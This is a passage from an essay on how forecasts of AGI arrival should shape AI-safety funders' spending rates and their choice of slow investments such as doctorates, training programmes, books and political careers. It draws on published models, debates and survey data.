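| 3 years | 10% | $0.16 |
| 10 years | 50% | $0.82 |
| 14 years | 61% | $1.00 |
| 30 years | 79% | $1.31 |

The foundation should spend now if the median AGI timeline is ten years, and save if it is thirty. Holding money for *t* years multiplies its value by e^((*r* − *h*)*t*), where *r* is the return and *h* is the hazard rate, so saving is better whenever *r* is larger than *h*. With a 5% return, the two are equal at a median of 0.693/0.05, or about 14 years.

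This formula is too simple to guide a foundation's spending. If saving is better this year, the formula makes it better every year, so the foundation would never spend anything. The main problem is that it ignores diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the good a foundation does in each period is proportional to the square root of what it spends, and that it divides its money between now and ten years' time. It should then spend 98% now if the median timeline is three years, 71% if it is ten and 49% if it is thirty. The timeline still matters a lot, but there is no longer a sudden switch from spending to saving at 14 years.

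The rate of return matters about as much as the timeline. At 10% a year the break-even median falls to about seven years, and at 20% to less than four. Someone who holds shares in AI companies might hope for returns like that. But those shares will probably rise fastest if AGI is close, which would leave the owner little time to spend the gains. If AI progress disappoints, the owner will have plenty of time to spend the money, but the shares will be worth less.

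The case for spending now also depends heavily on the assumption that money is useless after AGI arrives. With a ten-year median timeline, saving becomes the better choice if a dollar keeps more than about 21% of its usefulness after AGI. With a three-year median, the threshold is 56%.

The formula also ignores that some early spending makes later spending more effective. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considers several reasons why the value of work depends on when it is done. People can see a problem more clearly when it is close, which favours waiting. But a field's direction is easier to change while the field is young, and some research has to happen in sequence, however many people are available at the end.

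The best time to give also depends on how much other donors will spend. Dickens (2020), in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, found that giving later looked better in the simplest model, where the movement doesn't grow and nobody outside it spends anything. The faster the movement or outside spending grows, the better giving now looks. A donor who expects many others to give later therefore has more reason to fund work now that nobody else is funding yet.

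### Two models of the best spending rate

A year later, Dickens (2021), *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, modeled whether shorter timelines call for faster spending. In the model, all safety donors act as one and decide once a decade how much to spend on research. AGI's arrival date and the amount of research needed are both uncertain, and each follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail. If donors haven't paid for enough research when AGI arrives, everyone dies. If they have, the outcome is worth the logarithm of their remaining money, which they can spend on other good things. The best spending schedule is the one with the highest expected value.

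Donors should spend faster when the median estimate for AGI is sooner, but no more than 5% of their money a year even if it is only a decade away. In that case, they should spend at that rate for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI still hasn't come. With a median of about 2050, the typical survey answer at the time, spending peaks at 3% a year. With a median 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

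That low ceiling depends on what money is worth after AGI. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the share spent each decade in his model was much larger, sometimes everything. He worried that this made the question trivial, since donors with only one thing to buy will obviously buy a lot of it. But a foundation that exists to prevent AI takeover may have only one thing to buy, so it should give the draft's result more weight.

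In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) model a single funder and assume that money has no value of its own after AGI. The funder can buy research, which includes trained researchers and safe AI models as well as knowledge, and influence over how companies develop AI, whether through laws or personal contacts. Unspent money grows at 20% a year at first, the movement's recent rate, and that rate falls to 8.5% over about ten years.

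Spending on research and spending on influence both have steep diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast, and doubling the influence budget makes influence grow only 1.15 times as fast. Research goes out of date at about 3% a year. Influence loses half its value every 2.8 years and gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Together, research and influence determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as preparedness rises. For every possible date, Cook and Corlouer multiply the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance of success if it does. They discount each result by 2% a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes, and add up the results. The best spending schedule is the one that makes this total largest.

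The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's money. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule did than spending 4% a year indefinitely. The authors thought donors were spending even less than that, at most 3% a year.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
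| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

These rates are approximate, and the authors elsewhere give different figures for the last two in the bottom row, 6% and 6.5–9%.

The three median dates, 2030, 2040 and 2050, were about eight, 18 and 28 years away when the analysis was written. In the medium case, moving the median from 2030 to 2050 cuts the best spending rate from 30% to 10%. The funder's money grows by roughly 14% a year on average over the same period, so, as in the simple calculation, a funder with the short timeline should run its endowment down, while one with the long timeline should let it grow. Most of the change comes from moving the median from 2030 to 2040, and moving it from 2040 to 2050 makes little difference. Getting the rate wrong also matters less as AGI gets further away. If the problem is hard and the median is 2050,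 the best schedule is less than 2% better than the crude one, so a funder in that position could reasonably stop worrying about finding the best schedule.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far away. A funder facing a hard problem starts near the bottom of the S-shaped curve, like the pessimists who would rather prepare for late AGI. With decades available, it can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part. With only eight years, it has to spend what it has, even though that may not be enough.

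When Cook and Corlouer assumed slower growth in the movement's money, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what donors were actually spending. A higher discount rate raised the best rate. In the forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader thought 2% a year was far too high for catastrophes unrelated to AI, and a lower figure would favour slower spending. When Cook replaced single guesses with ranges for nearly every input, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Those figures come from a small number of simulations, but they are probably better advice than any single cell of the table for a funder who is unsure of both the date and the difficulty.

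The model's roughly 40 inputs are weak. Cook says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The model also leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially on long timelines. Weeks before FTX collapsed, they put the movement's total funds at $32.3 billion, including $17 billion that belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Neither the 5% formula nor their main model includes the risk that saved money will be lost.

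Their second model separates things that grow, such as skills and trust, from urgent work that soon loses its value, such as applying safety methods to current systems. If the median forecast for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the funder should put no more than about 3% of its capacity a year into urgent work. If the median is 2030, it should put in between 5% and 10%. Urgent work peaks after the single most likely year for AGI. This is reasonable because the most likely year in a log-normal forecast comes before the median, so more than half the probability is still to come when that year arrives. A reader in the same forum discussion had wondered whether the late peak was absurd enough to refute the model.

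A more recent rule, which one donor with a large charitable fund devised for personal use, needs far fewer inputs and can be worked out on paper. The donor would like to give equal amounts each year until transformative AI arrives. If that is equally likely to take five years or ten, the rule spreads half the fund over five years and half over ten, so the donor gives 15% of the original fund a year for five years and then 5% a year for five more. For a log-normal forecast with a seven-year median, giving starts at about 20% a year. If the forecast keeps its shape, the starting rate is inversely proportional to the median, so medians of eight, 18 and 28 years give rates of about 18%, 8% and 5%. These are well below the 30%, 12% and 10% in Cook and Corlouer's medium case, but they also fall steeply as the median gets later. The rule ignores investment returns, and it assumes rather than shows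 that giving should be even.

### Paying more for the same result

These models all concern how fast to spend a fixed sum. The date of AGI can also change how much a project is worth, as Carl Shulman pointed out in a reply to Brundage's essay on timelines. Some projects could use up nearly all the money available for AI safety. For those, he argued, doubling the chance of AGI within ten years doubles the chance that the result will be used, so it can justify paying twice as much.

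With a constant hazard rate, the chance of AGI within ten years is 21% if the median is thirty years and 50% if it is ten. A foundation with a thirty-year median might pay up to $1 billion for a project that is useful only if AGI arrives within ten years. If it switched to a ten-year median, it should be willing to pay up to $2.4 billion. If the project costs $1.5 billion, the foundation should therefore fund it under the ten-year median but not under the thirty-year one.

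Shulman's examples were funding an AI company that the donors trust, AI chip production and US political spending. Each could absorb billions of dollars a year, and the first two perhaps tens of billions. He also mentioned expensive pandemic protection, such as better protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases, which competes with AI projects for the same money. A shorter timeline raises the standard that the pandemic projects have to meet.

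The chance that AGI arrives first reduces the value of slow projects. Shulman's example was a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect. If the median forecast for AGI is 20 years, the technology is worth less than half as much, whatever the shape of the forecast, because the chance of no AGI is one half at year 20 and lower by year 30. With a constant hazard rate, it would keep 35% of its value. That figure would be 12.5% with a ten-year median and 50% with a thirty-year median.

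Brundage accepted that timelines could matter more for funding a company or buying computing power than for the policies he had in mind, and said he would mention this prominently if he rewrote the essay. He still thought it was easy to exaggerate how much these decisions depend on timelines. A trusted AI company might improve laws and public attitudes even if AGI took much longer. If funding one was a mistake, he expected the reason to be something like making companies race harder, rather than timing.

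A commenter on Wentworth's argument made a more specific objection about buying chips or chip companies to keep them away from AI developers. Buying the chips would raise prices within months, and manufacturers would make more within about two years. Buying the companies would bring in new competitors within about five. Either purchase would delay AI by a few years at most, so nobody would seriously consider it unless AGI were about five years away, and it wouldn't matter to the decision whether AGI was 30 or 100 years away.

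That argument is convincing about buying chips to cause a delay. It doesn't apply to Shulman's other examples, because a rival manufacturer can't undo an election result or replace a safety-minded company's influence in the same way. It also supports his general point, since a very expensive purchase would make sense if AGI were five years away but not if it were ten.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

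The 2022 model and the simple formula both treat AGI as a deadline. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors shouldn't. They expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and improve extremely fast, and think donors should do most of their giving during it. They think the stock market hasn't allowed for what AI will do, so investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then. AI systems that can replace human staff would also let organisations expand without the hiring difficulties that slow them today. A donor could pay for enormous amounts of research on defences against biological weapons, or on understanding how AI systems work, while larger institutions were still adapting.

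*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, by the charitable funding platform Manifund, reports that a draft of MacAskill's argument proposed that large donors give about 5% of their present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund proposes 30–50%. Spread over roughly three and a half years, those totals come to about 1.4% and 9–14% of the original budget a year, respectively.

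Manifund mainly argues that waiting shrinks a donor's share of all philanthropic money. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of the total. If that donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other AI shareholders might give will have grown tenfold as well, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of $1 trillion. The donor's share falls because so many others will have started giving, not because of the growth, which everyone shares. If a donor's impact is proportional to their share, waiting is better only if what philanthropists achieve in the later year matters more than 50 times as much as what they achieve this year. Someone could believe that about an intelligence explosion, but it is a demanding condition.

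In Cook and Corlouer's model, starting with ten times as much money slightly more than doubled the value of the outcome, which is another reason to be careful about large multiples. Even if waiting could make the whole movement ten times richer and had no other downside, it would be a bad bet if the money had much more than an even chance of coming too late.

The expected returns are also in dispute. One investor thought it reasonable to expect 50–100% a year from funds that specialise in AI, given their record. The donor who devised the equal-giving rule replied that everyone else can see that record too, so prices should already reflect it, and that shares which do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. Investors who expect to beat the market need a reason why other people are still wrong. MacAskill and Davidson offer one, but a donor who accepts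 it is relying on the same forecast both for AI to make the investment grow and for there to be time to spend it.

Waiting does let donors learn. One donor put money into a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay only registered charities, and later decided that the best opportunities were not charities at all. Another person suggested accounting for this by lowering the investment return needed to justify waiting. Suppose a dollar given to a favourite project today is worth as much as $1.70 reserved for that project next year, but only as much as $1.40 of unrestricted money, because the donor may have found something better by then. Waiting is then better if investments will return more than 40%, instead of more than 70%. These figures are invented, but even the lower threshold is very high.

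Donors can learn some of what they need to know only by spending. Manifund thinks organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and that donors need practice at giving away large sums. MacAskill similarly worries that expanding philanthropy may depend on real-world experience that AI labour can't speed up. He also says the best use of money now may be to prepare donors to give faster at the crucial time. Manifund replies that ordinary giving already provides much of this preparation, because today's grants create the organisations that can use larger ones later. Much of the gap between 5% and 50% therefore depends on how many current grants count as preparation.

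Whether to save also depends on what a donor wants to prevent. Manifund objects that giving hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems and asking them to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Another critic thinks that by then humanity will either have lost already or be doing so well that money is plentiful. Both objections are strong if the goal is to prevent takeover, because AI may take over during an intelligence explosion. They are weaker for someone who, like MacAskill, thinks futures without a takeover could differ enormously in value and wants to influence which one people get. Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, presumably because they can give everything to today's best projects without running into diminishing returns.

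### Is money or good projects scarcer?

In 2021 one reader objected that Dickens's model focused on money when safety work seemed to be shorter of people, and that Open Philanthropy appeared to decide how much to save by whether it could find good projects, not by its timelines. Dickens agreed that the best spending rate might not matter if nobody could spend that fast, but thought it would matter once the field could grow. Cook and Corlouer also acknowledged that funders seemed to have too few people to assess applications and too few projects that could use large sums well. Their model leaves out both shortages.

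By 2025 some people were arguing that money was short. One group urging AI-company shareholders to sell and donate estimated that the safety community was worth tens of billions of dollars but spent only hundreds of millions a year, mostly because it couldn't sell its assets yet. The group said good projects were struggling to raise money. It also estimated that safety advocates spent about $10 million a year trying to influence US policy, while opponents of regulation had just announced more than $100 million. A reader replied that the largest foundations could already spend ten times as much if they wanted to, and blamed the shortage on their caution and failure to expand grantmaking.

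These accounts are compatible, because a good project can run out of money while a foundation has billions unspent if nobody there has time to assess the project or is willing to take the risk. Judgement is then scarcer than money, so a donor who can recognise good projects without much help is more valuable than their wealth alone suggests.

Potential charitable funding from Anthropic grew very quickly in 2026. In February, when the company was worth $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the seven founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth at $37.8 billion. After the company's stock market debut in November, KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued them at $112 billion. That is 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. UA.News's *Anthropic’s IPO could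 direct up to $156 billion to charity* reported a separate TechCrunch estimate that a company fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching donations could total about $156 billion.

Much less than that will reach AI safety, and not immediately. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledges are voluntary and they can withdraw them, as Dagens PS noted in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Within a week of the debut, the shares had fallen below their initial price. About $80 billion of TechCrunch's total is the company's fund, which first committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on workers. The fund can't use its shares to pay for lobbying or political donations, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. Employees who use donor-advised funds can't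 freely pay for political work either. So money for influencing laws and elections could stay scarce even if money for research becomes plentiful.

Jeff Kaufman, who leads a project to detect new pathogens, wrote in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that he planned to give more that year. He expected donations from people influenced by effective altruism to go much further in the following few months than in a few years. His argument depends on the new Anthropic donors wanting to fund the same things, not on a short AGI timeline. That assumption is safer for technical research than for campaigns to pause AI, which Anthropic's shareholders may not want to fund.

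Large funders seem to think they will soon struggle to find ways to spend their money. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organisation might grow a lot, partly because "we want to spend faster". Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Both were talking about philanthropy in general, but the problem is probably worse in AI safety, where organisations are few and mostly small.

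A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose safety organisations can use $300 million this year and can grow by half every year without wasting much. They could use about $2 billion over the next three years and about $50 billion over the next ten. If AGI is three years away, the pledges are already many times what the field could use, and a donor who saves for the final year will probably find that other donors still have money to give too. In that case, grants made before spring 2027 are worth more, as are grants to people who can start and assess new projects. If AGI is ten years away, the field could use a large part of the new money, but only if someone pays for the early growth. If it is thirty years away, a foundation can save much of its endowment, though it would still have to fund enough work now to build something worth expanding later.

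## Which slow investments in people and institutions still pay?

A foundation that pays for a five-year doctorate will probably get little from it if AGI is three years away, but if AGI is thirty years away, the new researcher could have decades of useful work ahead. Books, new organisations and political careers also have a long payback time, which is the time between paying for a project and its first useful results. A slow project can still be the best choice if its results are good enough, and the constant-hazard formula gives a rough idea of how good they need to be.

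### How much better a slow project has to be

Suppose someone can start work now and do one unit of good a year, or prepare for *d* years and then do *m* units a year. Their work counts only until AGI arrives, so the work of year *t* counts with probability e^(−*ht*), where *h* is the hazard rate. Adding up all future years gives an expected total of 1/*h* for starting now and *m* × e^(−*hd*)/*h* for preparing first. These are equal when

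*m* = e^(*hd*) = 2^(*d*/median).

A delay as long as the median estimate of the time until AGI halves the chance that results arrive in time to be used, so they need to be twice as good as immediate results. This also applies to a project with a single result, such as a report.

| Delay | Median 3 years | Median 10 years | Median 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.26 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
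| 5 years | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| 10 years | 10 | 2 | 1.26 |

For slow projects, the difference between a median AGI estimate of three years and one of ten matters far more than the difference between ten and thirty. Moving the median from thirty years to ten raises the standard for a five-year project by about a quarter, a difference few people could detect when comparing two grant applications. Moving it from ten years to three more than doubles the standard. On the logarithmic measure from the debate about Brundage's essay, the two changes are about equally important. They differ here because the standard depends on the yearly chance of AGI, which rises by about four percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second.

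In Levin's example, a two-year master's degree that makes someone 40% more effective would be worth taking if the median AGI timeline is ten years, but not if it is three. The break-even point is a median of about four years.

Real careers differ from this model in ways that can change the answer. They end, for one thing, and doctoral students usually do some useful research before they graduate. Some skills may also remain useful after AGI arrives. Here is how each change affects the multiplier for a five-year delay:

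| Assumption | Median 3 years | Median 10 years | Median 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| The career ends 40 years from now | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| The student is half as productive as a worker while training | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| The career ends after 40 years, and work keeps a tenth of its value after AGI | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.21 |

The last row makes the biggest difference to people who expect AGI soon. With a three-year median, most of a 40-year career comes after AGI, so the work done in those years adds up even at a tenth of its value. Assuming that it keeps that tenth is reasonable for someone who hopes to influence how people govern a world with AGI, but not for someone who only wants to prevent a takeover.

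### Books and movements

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, which includes planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for it to come out, and at least another year after that. He thinks transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have and needs to be only 1.25 times as good as something he could finish immediately. Assuming a constant hazard, that multiplier would be slightly higher, at 1.33, with his median of 2038, and 3.2 with a three-year median.

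Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he decided there was no time for another, and he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. People have since told him that the book led them to work on these risks. Bergal (2026) gives two examples in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Gabriel Wu received a copy when he started at Harvard and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Ryan Kidd, who runs a training programme for safety researchers, says the book convinced him to work on AI immediately.

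These stories are about an unusually successful book. Bergal, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds recruitment and training, warns that a few books, blogs and videos have most of the influence and that most authors shouldn't expect to reach many people. For most prospective authors, the chance that nobody reads the book is a bigger problem than the chance that AGI arrives first, and they should allow for a small readership before applying the multiplier.

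Organisations and movements can grow, an advantage that books mostly lack. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members. Ord also remembers meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, a term Ord didn't yet understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

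A movement's work is worth more in expectation each year if its output grows fast enough to more than offset the chance that AGI arrives first. That takes growth of about 26% a year if the median AGI timeline is three years, 7% if it is ten and 2% if it is thirty. Forethought cites historical growth of 10–25% a year for effective altruism, which is enough for the two longer timelines but not quite enough for the shortest. That growth may not be typical, since successful founders are more likely to tell their stories, and a new movement may not grow at all.

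Ord guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to pay off, and would otherwise be someone's best, will still be their best about half the time once they allow for AGI timelines. With his median, the multiplier for those delays is between 1.3 and 1.8. He points out that people's best options are often several times better than their second best, so his guess seems reasonable for his timeline. With a three-year median, the multiplier is between 3.2 and 10, and few slow options would still be the best choice.

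### How quickly training programmes work

A funder who wants more safety researchers may not have to wait for them to finish doctorates. MATS, the programme Kidd runs, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks. Each fellow in its summer 2026 programme received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing power, housing, meals and travel. MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years. It says about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded organisations or companies in the field.

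A MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 gives some idea of how soon fellows publish. In the two newest groups, whose members had barely finished, 12 of 33 respondents had published something since the programme, compared with 22 of 30 in the two groups before them. These figures are probably too high for MATS fellows as a whole, because successful alumni are more likely to answer a survey. The survey's employment figures are less useful because they are inconsistent. In MATS's table, at least 83% of respondents in every group worked at an AI safety organisation, but the commentary gives the share as 50–80% or more.

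The survey also can't show what the fellows would have done without MATS. In the 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. Ten percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and some alumni had already received similar help elsewhere. A review of the profiles of 647 people from nine AI safety fellowships found that 15% of the MATS group had done another fellowship first.

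To apply the formula to MATS, suppose a fellow starts doing useful work a year after the programme begins. A one-year delay requires a multiplier of only 1.26, even with a three-year median. Suppose also that 80% of fellows enter the field and that a quarter of those would never have done so otherwise, so each fellow adds 0.2 researchers on average. The quarter is a guess, and is lower than the alumni's answers suggest. The table gives the expected work before AGI from those extra researchers, assuming their careers end 40 years from now. For comparison, it also gives the gain from a fellow who would have entered the field anyway but starts six months sooner.

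| Median | Extra researcher-years per fellow | Gain from starting six months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.7 | 0.37 years |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 0.46 years |
| 30 years | 5.0 | 0.49 years |

Even with a three-year median, 12 weeks of training produces about eight months of extra research, although someone still has to pay the researchers' salaries. The timeline hardly affects the value of getting people started sooner, but it strongly affects the value of recruiting people who would never have joined, because that depends on how long they can work. A funder unsure about timelines can therefore support fast programmes with some confidence and worry more about the quality of the trainees.

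Training programmes can also do harm if their graduates help AI companies build AGI faster. In the 2024 analysis, only 1.4% of MATS alumni worked on making AI more capable, but a commenter who appears to work at MATS said later data showed one alumnus in such a job for every eight in safety. This commenter thought one extra safety researcher outweighed many extra capabilities researchers, since far fewer people work on safety. Others blamed earlier efforts to recruit people concerned about AI risk for helping to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be a much larger harm than a few alumni working on capabilities. Bergal isn't very persuaded by the versions of this argument she has heard, because she thinks that without those efforts the world would have faced the same risks less prepared. Now that so much other money goes into AI, she expects new programmes to accelerate it much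 less than the early efforts may have.

### Are university students too slow?

Forethought lists outreach to school and college students among the projects that are much less valuable if AGI comes by 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. Bergal mostly disagrees about college students. When a reader asked whether short timelines favoured direct work over recruitment, she replied that short timelines somewhat weakened the case for working with high-school students. But she had often seen older people, including some university students, go from first getting seriously involved to doing useful work in less than a year.

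Some careers support her view. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety society, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood and took time off from his degree to work there. Others took much longer to enter the field. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015. He then took degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, and started safety research on the side in 2022. He paused his doctorate, did MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research. The book took about eight years to lead to Apollo, but MATS worked quickly because he already had the skills he needed.

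Bergal says she chose her examples rather than sampling them. She also looked for people who had started safety work within the past five years and were already doing something important, which favours people who progressed quickly. Her team's broader 2023 survey covered 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 25% of them listed a university group among the four main influences on their careers. But many respondents came through organisations that do this kind of recruitment, and they knew that a funder of those organisations was running the survey. The survey is good evidence that university groups influence people, but it doesn't measure how long the influence takes to produce useful work.

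A student group can be worthwhile on short timelines even if most of its members take years to start useful work. Suppose one member in five starts after a year and the rest after six. If the median time to AGI is three years, the members who start early provide 44% of the group's expected value, compared with 22% if the median is thirty years. An organiser who expects AGI soon should therefore put more effort into finding people who can start quickly and helping them take a semester off. That could matter to Kairos, which supports university groups and runs a mentoring programme. In September 2026 it announced that it had raised $50 million, according to the forum index *Building the field of AI safety*.

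### Will later researchers be as useful?

The multiplier gives a year of research the same value whenever someone does it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building non-profit, assumed in a 2023 model that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. The organisation reasoned that new research fields often grow exponentially, so people who join early have much more influence on a field's size and direction. It also acknowledged the opposite view, that later research is better because researchers will have more advanced AI systems to study.

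A student in the third year of a US degree would finish a doctorate in about eight years. On the Center's assumption, it takes six years of research done then to match one year done today. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, less than a quarter of a year would be enough. The Center didn't calculate the effect of AGI arriving first, which would multiply these figures as follows:

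| Value of research | Median 3 years | Median 10 years | Median 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% a year | 38 | 10 | 7 |
| Stays the same | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Rises by 20% a year | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Moving down a column changes the requirement about 26-fold, while shortening the median AGI timeline from thirty years to three changes it about fivefold. A funder choosing between undergraduates and working researchers may therefore learn more by asking how quickly safety research loses value than by asking when AGI will arrive.

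The 20% figure seems too high for most recruits. It is more plausible for someone who starts a new line of research than for the 600th person to join an established field. The field has grown quickly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of 620 full-time technical staff in 2025, more than the 484 that a 2022 model had predicted. If this growth continues, an ordinary researcher who joins in eight years will probably matter less than one who joins now.

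AI may also reduce the value of human researchers before AGI arrives. A commenter on Bergal's essay expected AI to outdo top human experts by 2028. They guessed that half the people who start in safety during the next year will always be worse at AI research than the best AI systems, and they would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. Another person replied that most people in AI safety have influence by helping others understand the situation, not through research, and that new recruits would use AI to improve their own work. The first commenter accepted that their own argument was much weaker for policy and communications.

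MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and concluded that organisations were hiring very selectively and that automation was raising the standard people had to meet. If half of all new recruits never contribute, the three-year-median estimate for MATS falls from 0.7 extra researcher-years per fellow to about 0.35, which is still more than the 12 weeks the programme takes. A five-year doctorate would need a multiplier of 6.3 instead of 3.2, and a student starting one now would have to guess what human researchers will still be useful for in 2031.

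### Junior politicians and China

Some projects on Forethought's list can't be done quickly. Candidates can use state offices or relatively junior national ones as stepping stones to more powerful positions, but this takes years. If it takes ten, a junior candidate has to be 10, 2 or 1.26 times as good an investment as someone who already has power, for median AGI timelines of three, ten and thirty years respectively. A donor with a three-year median should almost always prefer someone who already has power. With a ten-year median, it seems possible for a junior candidate to be good enough, since supporting one often costs much less.

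A safety community in China would also take a long time to build, but it has an advantage that the formula leaves out. China is more likely to lead AI development if AGI comes late, so its attitude to safety will matter more in the scenarios where the community has time to develop. If that makes the community twice as valuable as a comparable project elsewhere, it can still be worth funding when it would take ten years to pay off and the median estimate for AGI is ten years away.

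Forethought warns that delaying such work sometimes means losing something. Waiting three years to see whether AGI arrives before funding a ten-year project doesn't help if the yearly chance of AGI stays constant until it arrives. With a median of ten years, waiting gives the funder a 19% chance of avoiding a wasted grant, but it also lowers the expected benefit by 19%. A project worth starting in three years is therefore worth more if it starts now.

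Waiting makes sense if the next few years are unusually risky. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within three years and, if it doesn't, the median estimate becomes thirty years after that. A project costs 0.5 and produces a benefit of 1 if it finishes before AGI. If it starts now, it has a 43% chance of finishing in time, for an expected loss of about 0.07. If the funder waits three years and AGI hasn't arrived, the project then has a 79% chance of finishing in time, for an expected gain of 0.29. Since there is a 50% chance of reaching that point without AGI, the plan to wait is worth about 0.15. Someone who thinks AGI will come either very soon or much later therefore has a good reason to delay slow projects, provided they can still be started later.

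### Different strategies before and after 2030

In 2022 Siméon Campos replied to Brundage that timelines should affect strategy if they differ by more than a couple of years. He compared AGI before 2030, then about five to ten years away, with AGI 15–20 years away or later, and gave the chance that each strategy was more promising on one timeline than on the other:

| Better if AGI comes before 2030 | Better if AGI comes later |
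|---|---|
| Get existing AI companies to take safety more seriously (85%) | Build the wider community (90%) |
| Recruit senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%) | Build a safety community in China (80%) |
| Be wary of large coordination efforts (80%) | Coordinate with national governments (65%) |
| Focus on how companies govern themselves (75%) | |
| Avoid publicising AGI risk to the general public (60%) | |

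Campos thought fewer than 15 companies could build AGI before 2030, so persuading them one by one was feasible. Later, more than 50 companies might be able to, as well as governments. He also thought winning over a senior researcher was probably at least ten times as valuable over the following five years as winning over a junior one, though much harder.

A commenter complained that these percentages don't show how much better each strategy is. This is a serious problem for a funder, who could be 90% sure that community-building is better on long timelines without knowing whether the difference is large enough to affect a grant. The delay multiplier helps estimate that difference. If a new undergraduate recruit needs eight years to start contributing, the required yearly value falls from 6.3 to 1.7 when the median AGI timeline moves from three years to ten.

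Campos was probably too pessimistic about governments. He thought the US government would act on catastrophic AI risk only with strong public support, which would probably take more than seven years to build. Another commenter thought governments would play a central role before 2030 whatever campaigners did, as they had with cyber weapons. By mid-2026, one campaigner had counted 39 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control of AI, up from a handful in early 2023. This suggests political work can start to produce results in three or four years, although talking about a risk is much easier than passing a law.

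Campos also argued that people with short timelines should accept more risk because they have less time to look for safer strategies. Another reader was "extremely worried" by this advice. The reader thought such gambles appeal only to people who are overconfident about when AGI will arrive, and that the gains if it comes early usually wouldn't justify the damage if it doesn't. The reader added that moving a median estimate by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given date by only a few percentage points.

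That last point was more convincing when most median forecasts were distant. With a constant hazard, moving the median from five years away to three raises the chance of AGI within seven years from 62% to 80%. The warning about damage is still sound. If a gamble does 10 units of good when AGI comes early and 5 units of harm when it comes late, it is worthwhile only if the chance of early AGI is above one third. People who are too confident about early AGI will be the most willing to try the gamble, and one of them acting alone can do the harm.

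Campos answered that large funders should consider the whole range of dates, but that they were often too cautious about projects whose main risk was failure. He gave the example of a funder who wants an organisation to exist and has found good but not ideal founders. Finding better ones would take two years and make the organisation 30% more valuable. To justify that delay, the organisation would have to become 1.6 times as valuable if the median AGI timeline is three years, but only 1.15 times as valuable if it is ten. The funder should therefore back the available founders in the first case and keep looking in the second. With a thirty-year median, the funder should also keep looking, and could wait more than ten years for the same improvement.

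## Which research agendas depend on the date?

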